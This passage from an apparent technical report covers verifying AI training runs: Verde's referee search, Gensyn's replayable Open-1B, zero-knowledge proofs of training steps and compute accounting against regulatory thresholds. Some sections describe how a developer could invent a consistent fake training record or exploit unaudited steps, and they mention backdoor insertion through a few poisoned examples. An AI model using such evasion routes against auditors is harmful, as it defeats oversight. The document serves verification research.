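Exact replay allows disputes about very long runs to be settled with very little computation. Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, adapts an older method called refereed delegation. A client gives the same training job to two or more workers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee works out which result is false. The client can act as referee with only a modest computer.

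Suppose two workers each train for 80,957 steps, the length of Gensyn's run. They agree on the starting weights but not the final ones, so at some step they began with the same weights and ended with different ones. To find it, the referee asks both for the hash of their checkpoint after step 40,478. If the hashes match, the workers diverged after that step, and otherwise they diverged at or before it. This halves the range, and the referee repeats the comparison until one step remains. Sixteen halvings cover only 65,536 steps, so this run needs 17. By the end, the referee has received 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

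In practice, Verde uses fewer, larger rounds. Each worker saves only a limited number of checkpoints because hashing the model after every step is slow. In one test, hashing 8 billion parameters and the optimizer's averages took about 15 seconds. With 20 checkpoints, the workers send all 20 hashes at once, retrain the disputed stretch while saving 20 more checkpoints within it, and repeat. This run would take four rounds, and each worker would retrain about 5.3% of it (1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000). Saving 100 checkpoints cuts the retraining to about 1% but takes five times the storage.

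The referee could now rerun the one disputed step, but for a large model even that takes a powerful machine and many gigabytes of data. Verde therefore narrows the dispute to a single operation within the step. Each worker lists every operation, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ. In the toy model, an honest worker reports a new weight of 2.6, and W, the dishonest worker from the earlier example, reports 1.9.

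| Operation | Honest worker | W |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: weight × input | 2 | 2 |
| Miss: prediction − target | −4 | −4 |
| Gradient: 2 × miss × input | −16 | −9 |
| New weight: old weight − 0.1 × gradient | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The lists first differ at the gradient. The referee calculates 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16 and rejects W's result without checking anything else.

Sometimes the referee doesn't have to calculate anything. If W had used a target of 4 instead of 6, the inputs in the two lists would differ, and the referee would check them against the committed data. If the operations differed, the referee would compare them with the declared model. W can't produce a new list to suit the dispute, because the checkpoint hash W already gave is the Merkle root of the original list.

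Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If even that is too much, the referee can split a large multiplication into smaller pieces and continue the search.

Without bitwise reproducibility, the referee could find an honest worker guilty.

### One honest worker

Verde guarantees that the client gets the correct result if at least one worker is honest, whereas a committee that votes needs an honest majority.

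Suppose a third of a large pool of workers is dishonest. If the client draws three at random, the chance that all three are dishonest is 1/27, or 3.7%. If seven workers decide by majority vote instead, the chance that most of them are dishonest is 17%. Three workers with a referee are therefore safer than seven voters, and use less than half the computation.

If every worker is dishonest, the client will accept a false result. Workers who collude can submit the same false hash, so no dispute arises. Agreement between two workers is therefore good evidence only if they are independent, and Arun and colleagues warn that even honest workers may share a fault if they use the same data centre. However, the workers may not need to be honest on principle. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, note that such protocols often seem to work when both sides are self-interested but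 have opposing goals. Two companies competing for a reward might meet that condition, but two subsidiaries of the same firm probably would not.

Verde at least doubles the computation, because two workers do the whole job. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this for most runs by having one trainer do the job and calling in an auditor only if the client suspects something. The auditor then repeats the run, and the trainer and auditor search for the point where their runs diverge. A judge with little computing power can examine the evidence and penalise either the trainer or an auditor who has raised a false alarm. This takes much less computation, but a run is never checked if the client doesn't suspect a problem.

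### The ledger's part in a dispute

A client who acts as referee doesn't need a blockchain. If the client doesn't take that role, a ledger can store the workers' commitments and their answers in each round, so nobody can revise an answer after seeing the other side's. It can also enforce deadlines, so a worker who is about to lose can't escape by not replying. Under the rules described by Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. A smart contract can also hold deposits and take the loser's.

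Blockchain developers already use this approach for ordinary transactions. Systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions away from the main chain and resolve disputes by a similar search.

The last calculation in a training dispute is hard to run on a blockchain. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues leave a blockchain-based referee to future work. Without one, the ledger can record how the parties narrowed the dispute to a single multiplication, but someone they trust has to do that multiplication elsewhere.

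### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters trained with RepOps from start to finish. The run used 400 billion tokens and 48 Nvidia H100 chips, and took 27.8 days of active training. By the formula C = 6ND, the training compute was about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/2,600 of the European threshold.

Donaghy and colleagues also built the same model in PyTorch, the standard training software, and compared the two versions' speeds in tokens per second, without hashing.

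| | One server (8 chips) | Six servers (48 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |

The version Gensyn used was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. The 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower on one server. The gap narrows with more servers mainly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between them, so a faster network might widen it again.

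Gensyn also hashed the training state after every step. This took about six seconds, out of a total of 28 for most steps. With hashing included, six servers processed 169,400 tokens per second, which is 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The run would have taken about four days at PyTorch's speed. Gensyn hopes to remove nearly all of the delay from hashing by computing the hashes on the graphics chips.

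These slowdowns are much larger than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured on an A100. Their tests used 32-bit numbers for both versions. PyTorch can use the chips' special circuits for 16-bit multiplication, which probably explains much of the difference.

Exactness also reduced the quality of Open-1B. Gensyn used 8-bit whole numbers for most of the multiplications, partly because its reproducible 16-bit version was about 1.6 times slower. By the end of training, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the PyTorch version trained on the same data. Slow training and limited resources also restricted the amount of data. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens and averages 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

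### Auditing Open-1B one step at a time

Gensyn published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth. An outsider can download a checkpoint and replay the next step on a single device, which may be an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The audit program works through the 48 chips' shares of the batch one after another and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. With six servers, for example, the order is

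((g1 + g2) + (g3 + g4)) + (g5 + g6),

where each g is the gradient from one server. If the resulting hash matches the published one, the declared data and procedure do produce that result. To check a step between two checkpoints, the auditor has to start from the earlier checkpoint and replay every step up to it.

The starting weights come from the published seed, so an auditor can regenerate them and rule out undeclared earlier training, as in proof-of-training-data.

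Donaghy and colleagues write that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. That claim is too strong, because only replaying the steps shows that they are correct. A step that nobody audited could have used undisclosed data.

Based on the speed of one server, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the whole run about 2.4 years. A thousand volunteers with one H100 each could finish together in about a day, but most people's computers are much slower. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have audited.

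Replaying only some of the steps gives limited assurance, for the same reason that sampling did with tolerance-based replay. If auditors honestly replay a random half of the steps, they have a 50% chance of missing a single false step. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples can be enough to insert a backdoor, so even a few unaudited steps could matter.

Auditors themselves may be careless or dishonest. Anyone can refute a false accusation by replaying the same step, but a false report that a step passed is harder to notice, since other auditors may move on to unchecked steps. Ideally, several unconnected people would replay each step, though this would take several times as much computation.

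Even a complete audit would leave two gaps. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, and every replay would repeat any error in the library. An independent version that produced the same bits would help guard against this. Replay also reproduces the effect of any poisoned document in the published data. Auditors would have the document, but somebody would still have to find it among 400 billion tokens.

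### Choosing between exactness and speed

If a training run costs $100 million in chip time, a fivefold slowdown adds $400 million. Few developers would accept that voluntarily, and a regulator would need a strong reason to require it. Replay within a measured tolerance adds far less cost, so it is probably the better choice when the main worry is a worker who skips steps to save money. Exact replay is more valuable when a tiny deviation could do serious harm, or when strangers need an unambiguous rule for settling disputes.

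A regulator could avoid some of the overhead by buying the same model of chip as the developer. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on matching chips with ordinary deterministic settings, though Jia and colleagues had not managed this in their 2021 experiments. A large run would also need a fixed order for adding gradients across machines. With this approach, only people with that model of chip could check the run.

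Even when the arithmetic is exact, an auditor needs the weights and optimizer averages from before the step, the batch of data and the training code. An Open-1B checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes, and anyone can download it. A Llama 3.1 checkpoint in the same number formats would be about 4 terabytes.

Verde reduces what the referee has to receive during a dispute, sometimes to the inputs of a single operation. But it increases the number of parties who hold the full model and dataset, because each worker needs both. That is acceptable for a client who owns both and rents computers from strangers. It is much harder for a company whose weights are its most valuable secret. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only with auditors to whom the trainer is willing to show the weights. They suggest that a client could have two competing providers audit each other. For the largest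 models, that would mean giving the weights to a rival, so the realistic auditor is a government body or a contractor working inside the developer's own data centre.

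## Cryptographic proofs of training steps

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince outsiders that a training step is correct without showing them the weights. The proof is data that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. For a training step, the statement is roughly that the developer knows weights and a batch of data that match published commitments, and that the declared procedure turns them into weights that match a new commitment.

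*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives such a statement for a whole run. The public part contains hashes of the starting and final models, a description of the procedure and a commitment to the dataset. The batches, intermediate results and optimizer averages stay private. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, while someone with a false statement has a negligible chance of producing one unless they can break the underlying cryptography.

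### Checking a proof on a ledger

Blockchain nodes can't repeat every training step of a large model, but they can check a proof of the training with much less computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes that a laptop could check in milliseconds. A thousand nodes could easily check it before accepting an entry, and a smart contract could pay the worker as soon as the proof passes. The system wouldn't need a trusted committee, a deposit or a referee.

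This is the only case in which a ledger can confirm that a large training update is correct, as well as that somebody submitted it. The nodes still depend on the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the statement being proved. For example, if worker W commits to a dataset in which the toy example's target is 4 instead of 6, W can give a valid proof of the wrong update.

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, give the example of banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. Each bank could prove that it trained correctly on its own records without revealing its customers' transactions, but the proof would not show that the records were genuine.

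### One step from prover to verifier

The prover first turns the training step into equations between whole numbers. These numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 101, then 100 + 3 equals 2, and −40 equals 61. Mathematicians call such a system a finite field.

In the toy model, the weight is 1, the input is 2, the target is 6 and the learning rate is 0.1. To avoid fractions, the prover can count everything except the input in tenths, so the weight becomes 10 and the target becomes 60.

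| Equation | In tenths | With a prime of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction = weight × input | 20 | 20 |
| Miss = prediction − target | −40 | 61 |
| Gradient = 2 × miss × input | −160 | 42 |
| Change = gradient ÷ 10 | −16 | 85 |
| New weight = weight − change | 26 | 26 |

The prover commits to all of these values. If W claims a new weight of 19 (that is, 1.9), the last equation no longer balances. Checking the equations one at a time would repeat the whole calculation, so the verifier can instead multiply each equation's error by a random number and ask for the total. The total is zero if every equation balances; otherwise, it has only a 1 in 101 chance of being zero in this example. Real systems use primes of 31 to about 256 bits and arrange their challenges so that this chance is negligible.

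A random challenge also makes it possible to check a matrix multiplication with less work than doing it. Suppose the prover claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50].

The verifier picks a random column vector, say (2, 3). Multiplying the second matrix by it gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (104, 236). The claimed product times (2, 3) is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239. This check, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about n² operations instead of n³ for n × n matrices.

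Most provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which suits data that the verifier can't see. The prover claims that a committed list of about a million numbers has a certain total. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the prover uses it to merge the two halves of the list into one list half as long. The prover also sends a short summary, which the verifier compares with the one from the previous round. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.

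Thousands of blockchain nodes can't each send their own random numbers, so the prover usually calculates the challenges by hashing all its commitments so far. Changing a commitment to suit a challenge would also change the challenge.

Rounding and functions such as exponentials are hard to express in these equations. With a prime of 101, for example, 7 ÷ 10 is 31, because 10 × 31 = 310, which is 7 more than a multiple of 101. The prover therefore has to show separately that it rounded correctly, usually by proving that the remainder appears in a public table of allowed values. It handles exponentials and similar functions with tables of inputs and outputs.

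### Proving a slightly different computation

These shortcuts require exact arithmetic. In floating point, the two sides of the matrix check would add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the check would reject honest results. Nearly all existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. Their proofs cover a rounded version of the training step, which differs slightly from the computation a graphics chip normally performs.

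The proof covers the real run if the developer trains in the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof and starts each step from the weights just proved. If the developer instead trains in floating point and afterwards proves a whole-number imitation, small rounding differences will grow over many steps and produce two different models. The hash of the proved model will then not match the hash of the released one.

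Akgül and colleagues accept results within a fixed error budget, and their proof-friendly arithmetic made the models 2–3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, go further and let both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. Their method always accepts a claim within one threshold of the exact answer and almost always rejects a claim beyond a second, larger threshold, with no guarantee for claims in between. The result is theoretical, with no training prototype so far, and the precision it needs grows with the number of layers in the calculation, which is extremely large for training.

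Another option is to train in whole numbers from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the fast matrix check would work directly on 8-bit training with exact totals, although they know of no leading model trained entirely that way. The 8-bit arithmetic in Gensyn's Open-1B might therefore make a model's training easier to prove as well as to replay.

### From a thousand parameters to 13 billion

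*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than answering a question because a run is long, often uses random numbers and carries its state from one step to the next. Early systems handled only small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a model with about 1,000 parameters, and zkDL reached tens of millions. Kaizen followed in 2024. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiled the figures for all the systems below except VeriLoRA.

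| System | Parameters | Making commitments | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, whole run | 1,000 | 3,690 s | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen, one step | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit, one step | 3.5 million | included in proof | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 554 s | 249 s | 3.7 s |

At Kaizen's rate, it would take over two years to prove a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the image-model runs in the original proof-of-learning tests. ZKAudit is also slow, but it supports later audits. The developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then request any calculation on them, such as a search for a particular document, and get the answer with a proof that it is correct.

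VeriLoRA extended cryptographic proofs of training steps to large language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system under its earlier name. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on made of thin matrices. The proof covers the model's prediction, the gradient calculation and the update to the add-on. The 13 billion original weights do not change, so the proof does not need to cover updates to them.

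The figure of 249 seconds is for one step on a single example, using one Nvidia A100 chip. With the commitments, the total is about 13 minutes. If the time grows in proportion, a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 32 examples each would take one chip about 300 days to prove. Three hundred chips could do it in about a day, since different steps can be proved in parallel once the run is over.

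Checking may also be slower than the table suggests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured VeriLoRA's checking time at 14–31% of its proving time (Wang also helped design VeriLoRA). At that rate, a proof that takes 249 seconds to make would take at least about 35 seconds to check. The commitments for the largest model take up 233 megabytes. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so its nodes could not handle that much checking and data for every training step.

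### Folding many proofs into one

Developers can reduce the nodes' work by combining proofs. In the toy model, one proof might show that a step took the weight from 1 to 2.6, and another that the next step took it from 2.6 to 2.92. Someone who has both can make a new proof that two correct steps lead from 1 to 2.92. The new proof compares hashes to check that the weight at the end of the first step matches the weight at the start of the second. Ten rounds of combining proofs in pairs reduce a thousand proofs to one.

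The benefit for a ledger is large. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) applies a method of this kind to a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time. The final proof is 1.4 kilobytes and takes 7.9 milliseconds to check, however long the sequence. The prover's work still grows almost in proportion to the sequence length, with folding taking 59 seconds for 64 items and about 210 seconds for 256. The example covers only running the network, not training it.

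Akgül and colleagues fold fine-tuning steps and report 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, with a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. They don't give the size of the model, so it is hard to tell whether this improves on VeriLoRA. Their proof can also enforce a declared limit on the data, such as a maximum number of examples in one language, without revealing which examples the developer used.

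### Where the proving time goes

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers, while VeriLoRA's proofs use numbers about 256 bits wide. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the calculations on them use about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. VeriLoRA fits this on an 80-gigabyte chip by handling one layer at a time.

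Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found no single bottleneck. For the 7-billion-parameter model in VeriLoRA, opening commitments (proving what the committed values are) took 47% of the proving time for texts of 64 tokens but only 26% for texts of 2,048 tokens. In another prover, commitments took little of the time and sumcheck took over 80%. A chip that speeds up one operation may therefore speed up proving less than expected. For example, a chip that opened commitments ten times faster would cut VeriLoRA's proving time for the longer texts by only about 23%.

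Some of the proving time does not grow with the length of the text. Opening the commitments to the 13-billion-parameter model's fixed weights took about 12 seconds at every length, while the time to open those to intermediate values rose from 7 to 68 seconds. LoRA keeps these weights fixed, but full training changes all the weights at every step, so a prover could not reuse the commitments to them.

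Proofs of a model's answers have improved much faster than proofs of training. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, or about 2.6 tokens per second. Xia and colleagues cite a newer figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, using 8-bit whole numbers on one H100 chip.

### Proving how good the finished model is

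Liang and colleagues verify the finished model's loss rather than its training steps. The developer commits to the model, and an auditor then chooses some texts. The developer proves, without revealing the weights, that the committed model reaches a stated loss on those texts. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to them.

Liang and colleagues estimate that, for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters, making the proof takes about 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half hour, but only once per model. The proof covers a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers.

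The time is the same whether the model trained for a day or a year, because the proof involves only the finished weights. The proof therefore gives no evidence of how much compute the developer used. In the toy model, a developer could prove that a weight of 2.92 gives a squared error of 0.0256 on worker A's example. The proof would be equally valid if the developer had trained for two steps, copied the weight or guessed it.

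Liang and colleagues call their system a "proof of training", a name that could easily mislead a regulator. The system is useful for checking claims about a secret model's abilities or its behaviour on a safety test, but it does not support claims about the model's data, starting point or training procedure.

### A design for the largest runs

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the overhead of proving large-scale training was about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. At that rate, verifying a $100 million run would cost around $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this estimate for existing methods, but argue that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to 2–10%.

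Before training, the developer posts a commitment to the model's design, data and starting weights on a public ledger, and the auditor commits to a secret random seed. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain. After signing the end of the chain, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.

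The developer then reruns the chosen calculations on its own chips and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. Here, the program checks that each number matches the published hashes, then recalculates the chosen results. The auditor receives only the proof, so even the model's design stays secret.

Unlike earlier systems, this one checks the floating-point arithmetic the chip actually used. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, so that 6.5 becomes +1.625 × 2². It uses whole-number equations to check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded these parts correctly. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

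That takes a lot of computation, and the matrix shortcut doesn't work here, so the design reduces the work by sampling. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1, for a text of 2,048 tokens, produces about 34 million numbers. The auditor checks 4,605 of them, about 7,300 times fewer. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all the wrong ones is about 10^−20. The auditor also samples only some of the steps. This doesn't refute the 500,000-fold estimate, because the design proves only a tiny part of the run.

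Sampling steps has the same limits with cryptographic proofs as with replay. If an auditor fully checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 1 in 23,000, but it rises to 99% if only one step is false.

### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the system. Their cost estimates are for a run like Llama 3.1's on a budget of $100 million.

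| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected from a test version that added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for a mix of sampled checks | about 0.33% | Estimated |
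| Total | about 2–10% | Projected |

The largest item is also the only one measured from end to end. It is far smaller than the slowdown in Open-1B because the arithmetic has to repeat exactly only on chips of the same kind, but someone must write a new set of equations for each kind. The measured overhead rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so longer texts would probably add more overhead. The test left out a common arrangement in which several chips share each layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could add 6–10%, though they think the real effect would be smaller.

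The 0.33% for proofs pays for a fairly light audit, with thousands of small checks but only ten complete steps. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost around $14,000. Proving 1,000, as in the 1 in 23,000 example, would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, even if only a sample of the numbers in each step were checked. These prices assume each chip can prove a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

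Hardware errors are another difficulty. Chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error, and a run of this size might have about 100 to 1,000 such errors. If they fell in different steps, an audit of 1,000 complete steps would include one to ten of them, and for those steps the published hashes would not match the rerun. The auditor would need a rule for telling these errors from tampering, and nobody has one yet.

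Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype in about 36 months, or mid-2029. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done, even for a model with a million parameters. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if this proved impossible. The 36 months is therefore best read as a target.

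The design covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, select a small share of their weights for each token, and the design would need extra checks to show that these selections were correct. It also leaves out training across several data centres and reinforcement learning, where the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all of these as extensions that would not require a new design. Until somebody builds them, the method could verify only part of the training of many leading models.

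### Records of computations that never ran

A valid proof shows that published hashes are consistent with one another, but not that they came from a training run on a real machine. W could publish a hash for a starting weight of 1.7, then prove that the toy example changes it to 2.74. An audit of that step alone would pass because the arithmetic is correct, even though no training run ever contained a weight of 1.7. Checking the previous step should reveal that it didn't produce this weight, unless W had also made up a consistent history for it.

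The same problem exists on a larger scale. If the developer makes every commitment, it could publish a consistent record of a run that never took place on the declared chips, while those chips trained something else. If only a sample of steps is checked, the developer might not even have to compute the whole false run. A proof of every step would show that someone computed all the values, but not where or when. Anyone can compare the hash of public weights with the last commitment, but if the developer keeps the model to itself, the auditor can't tell whether the proved model is the one in use.

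Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore rely on the device on the network cables for evidence that the developer does not produce. The sampled numbers in a proof would have to match the traffic the device recorded as well as the developer's own hashes. To pass off an invented record, a developer would also have to send matching traffic through the cables. The auditor would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the device or added a cable that bypassed it.

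## From a verified record to a compute figure

If an auditor replays every training step of Open-1B, Gensyn's replayable language model, and every hash matches, the auditor knows which calculations produced the model. The record doesn't include the number of operations those calculations took, so someone still has to work it out.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate a model's training compute from its design or from how long the chips ran. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

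### Counting from the model's design

For a large dense language model, the Commission accepts the formula C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer who used the size of the dataset for D would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

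A verified record is good evidence for D, the amount of training data, because replaying a step confirms how much data that step used. Gensyn increased Open-1B's batch size during the run, and the number of steps in each phase follows from its published schedule.

| Phase | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1,272 | 3.15 million | 4 billion |
| Main | 75,446 | 4.72 million | 356 billion |
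| Late | 4,239 | 9.44 million | 40 billion |
| Whole run | 80,957 | | 400 billion |

With 1.61 billion parameters, 6ND gives about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. N could arguably exclude the roughly 0.26 billion parameters in the table where the model looks up each incoming token, because a lookup takes almost no arithmetic. Excluding them lowers the total to 3.2 × 10^21. The formula also omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another. Donaghy and colleagues' published speeds and utilization figures imply about 16% more operations per token, presumably because they include this work, which would raise the total to 4.5 × 10^21. Both alternatives are within the 30% error that the Commission allows.

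That margin matters more near a threshold. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that really took 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European limit.

### Counting from chip time

The other method uses the formula

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved on average. Gensyn used 48 H100 chips for 27.8 days, or about 2.4 million seconds. Donaghy and colleagues round the peak speed of an H100 to 10^15 operations per second. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, 30 times the figure from 6ND.

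Most of the gap comes from Gensyn's slow but exactly repeatable arithmetic. The causes multiply together:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Even ordinary PyTorch reaches only 26.6% of peak speed on these six servers | 3.76 |
| Gensyn's repeatable arithmetic is slower than PyTorch | 5.22 |
| Hashing the training state after every step takes extra time | 1.28 |
| 6ND leaves out some operations, and the run had short delays | 1.19 |
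| All together | 29.9 |

The European and Californian thresholds both concern operations used in training, so a developer should report about 3.9 × 10^21. The larger figure is only an upper limit on what the chips could have done at that speed. (Even that limit depends on the number format. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, which would double it.)

The chip-time method gives a sensible answer only with the right utilization, which is easy to get wrong. Donaghy and colleagues report about 5%, which gives 5.8 × 10^21 operations. That is 50% more than the 6ND estimate and outside the Commission's margin. The 5% matches the speed they measured with hashing turned off, but the 27.8 days include hashing. Over the whole run, utilization was about 3.9% by their own count of operations per token, or 3.4% by 6ND.

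A developer who didn't know the utilization might assume 50%, as the Commission does in two of its worked examples. For Open-1B, that would give a compute figure of 5.7 × 10^22, about 15 times too high. Chip-monitoring software can also mislead, because the "utilization" it reports is often the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, so a slow run can score nearly 100%.

Chip time may not provide an independent check on the operation count, because developers usually calculate utilization from that same count. They count operations from the model's design and divide by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in that time. Multiplying chip time by peak speed and this utilization returns the original count, including any errors. Chip time is independent evidence only if the utilization comes from another source, such as counters on the chips, or if the verifier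 treats the result as an upper limit.

### Repeated and discarded work

The two methods also give different figures when several machines repeat the same work. Suppose a run takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and each of the seven members of a committee performs every step. Their chips perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations in total, which is above the European threshold, but the model is no more capable than if one machine had trained it. Counting the repeats would discourage developers from having their training checked.

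The Commission lets providers leave out "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations, that don't make the model more capable. Replay seems to fit this description, although the guidelines don't mention it. With exact replay, a repeated step has the same starting hash, data and final hash as the original, so an auditor can recognise it and count the step only once.

The compute figure should exclude cryptographic proofs for the same reason. If proving a step took a thousand times as many operations as the step itself, the proofs alone would bring a run of 10^23 FLOP to California's threshold of 10^26. Hashing, by contrast, adds few arithmetic operations but takes a lot of time, so it inflates an estimate based on chip time unless the developer lowers the utilization figure to match.

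Discarded work is harder to classify, and Open-1B's training included a little of it. Gensyn trained the model in seven segments, starting each new one from the latest checkpoint, and so repeated some steps. With a checkpoint every hundred steps, six restarts would repeat at most about 600 steps, or less than 1% of the run. Gensyn also skipped ten updates after two batches produced unusually large gradients.

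In other runs, whether a model passes a threshold could depend on how discarded work is treated. A developer might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a first stage, try two ways of finishing the model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and keep the better one. The released model then took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the discarded attempt is included.

The guidelines can support either answer. They exclude exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. But if a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the work behind all 100, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. By that logic, the abandoned ending and the rejected updates in Covenant-72B's run should also count, even though none of that work reached the finished model.

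Some calculations are repeated within a single training step, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them for the gradient. Repeating the whole prediction this way raises the number of operations per parameter and token by a third, from six to eight. The Commission doesn't count the repeated operations, so a developer who estimates compute from chip time would have to subtract them.

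### Whole numbers and sparse models

Most of the multiplications in Open-1B's training used 8-bit whole numbers, so many of the operations weren't floating-point operations. California's threshold covers both whole-number and floating-point operations. The European law mentions only floating-point operations, and the guidelines say that all operations count equally "independently of floating-point precision". An argument that this wording excludes whole-number arithmetic would be weak, since the purpose is to measure the scale of training, and 6ND gives the same answer in either format. Heim and Koessler treat all types of operation alike, partly because the usual format could change.

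When all operations count equally, an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one, even though the 32-bit one takes far more circuitry. Two runs with the same total may therefore have needed very different amounts of hardware.

Sparse models can cause a much bigger error. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. If N is 37 billion, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. If N is 671 billion, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is right because the chips compute only with the parameters the model selects for each token. The Commission offers 6ND only for dense models. For others, the developer has to count the operations in one full pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes.

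In other cases, the chips do multiply by zeros, for example when a developer randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count these multiplications because the hardware performed them, even though they are unnecessary in theory.

### Synthetic data, teachers and earlier checkpoints

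The total so far covers one complete training run. Leading models usually also depend on computation outside that run. A developer may start with weights from an earlier project, have another model write some of the training text, or use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

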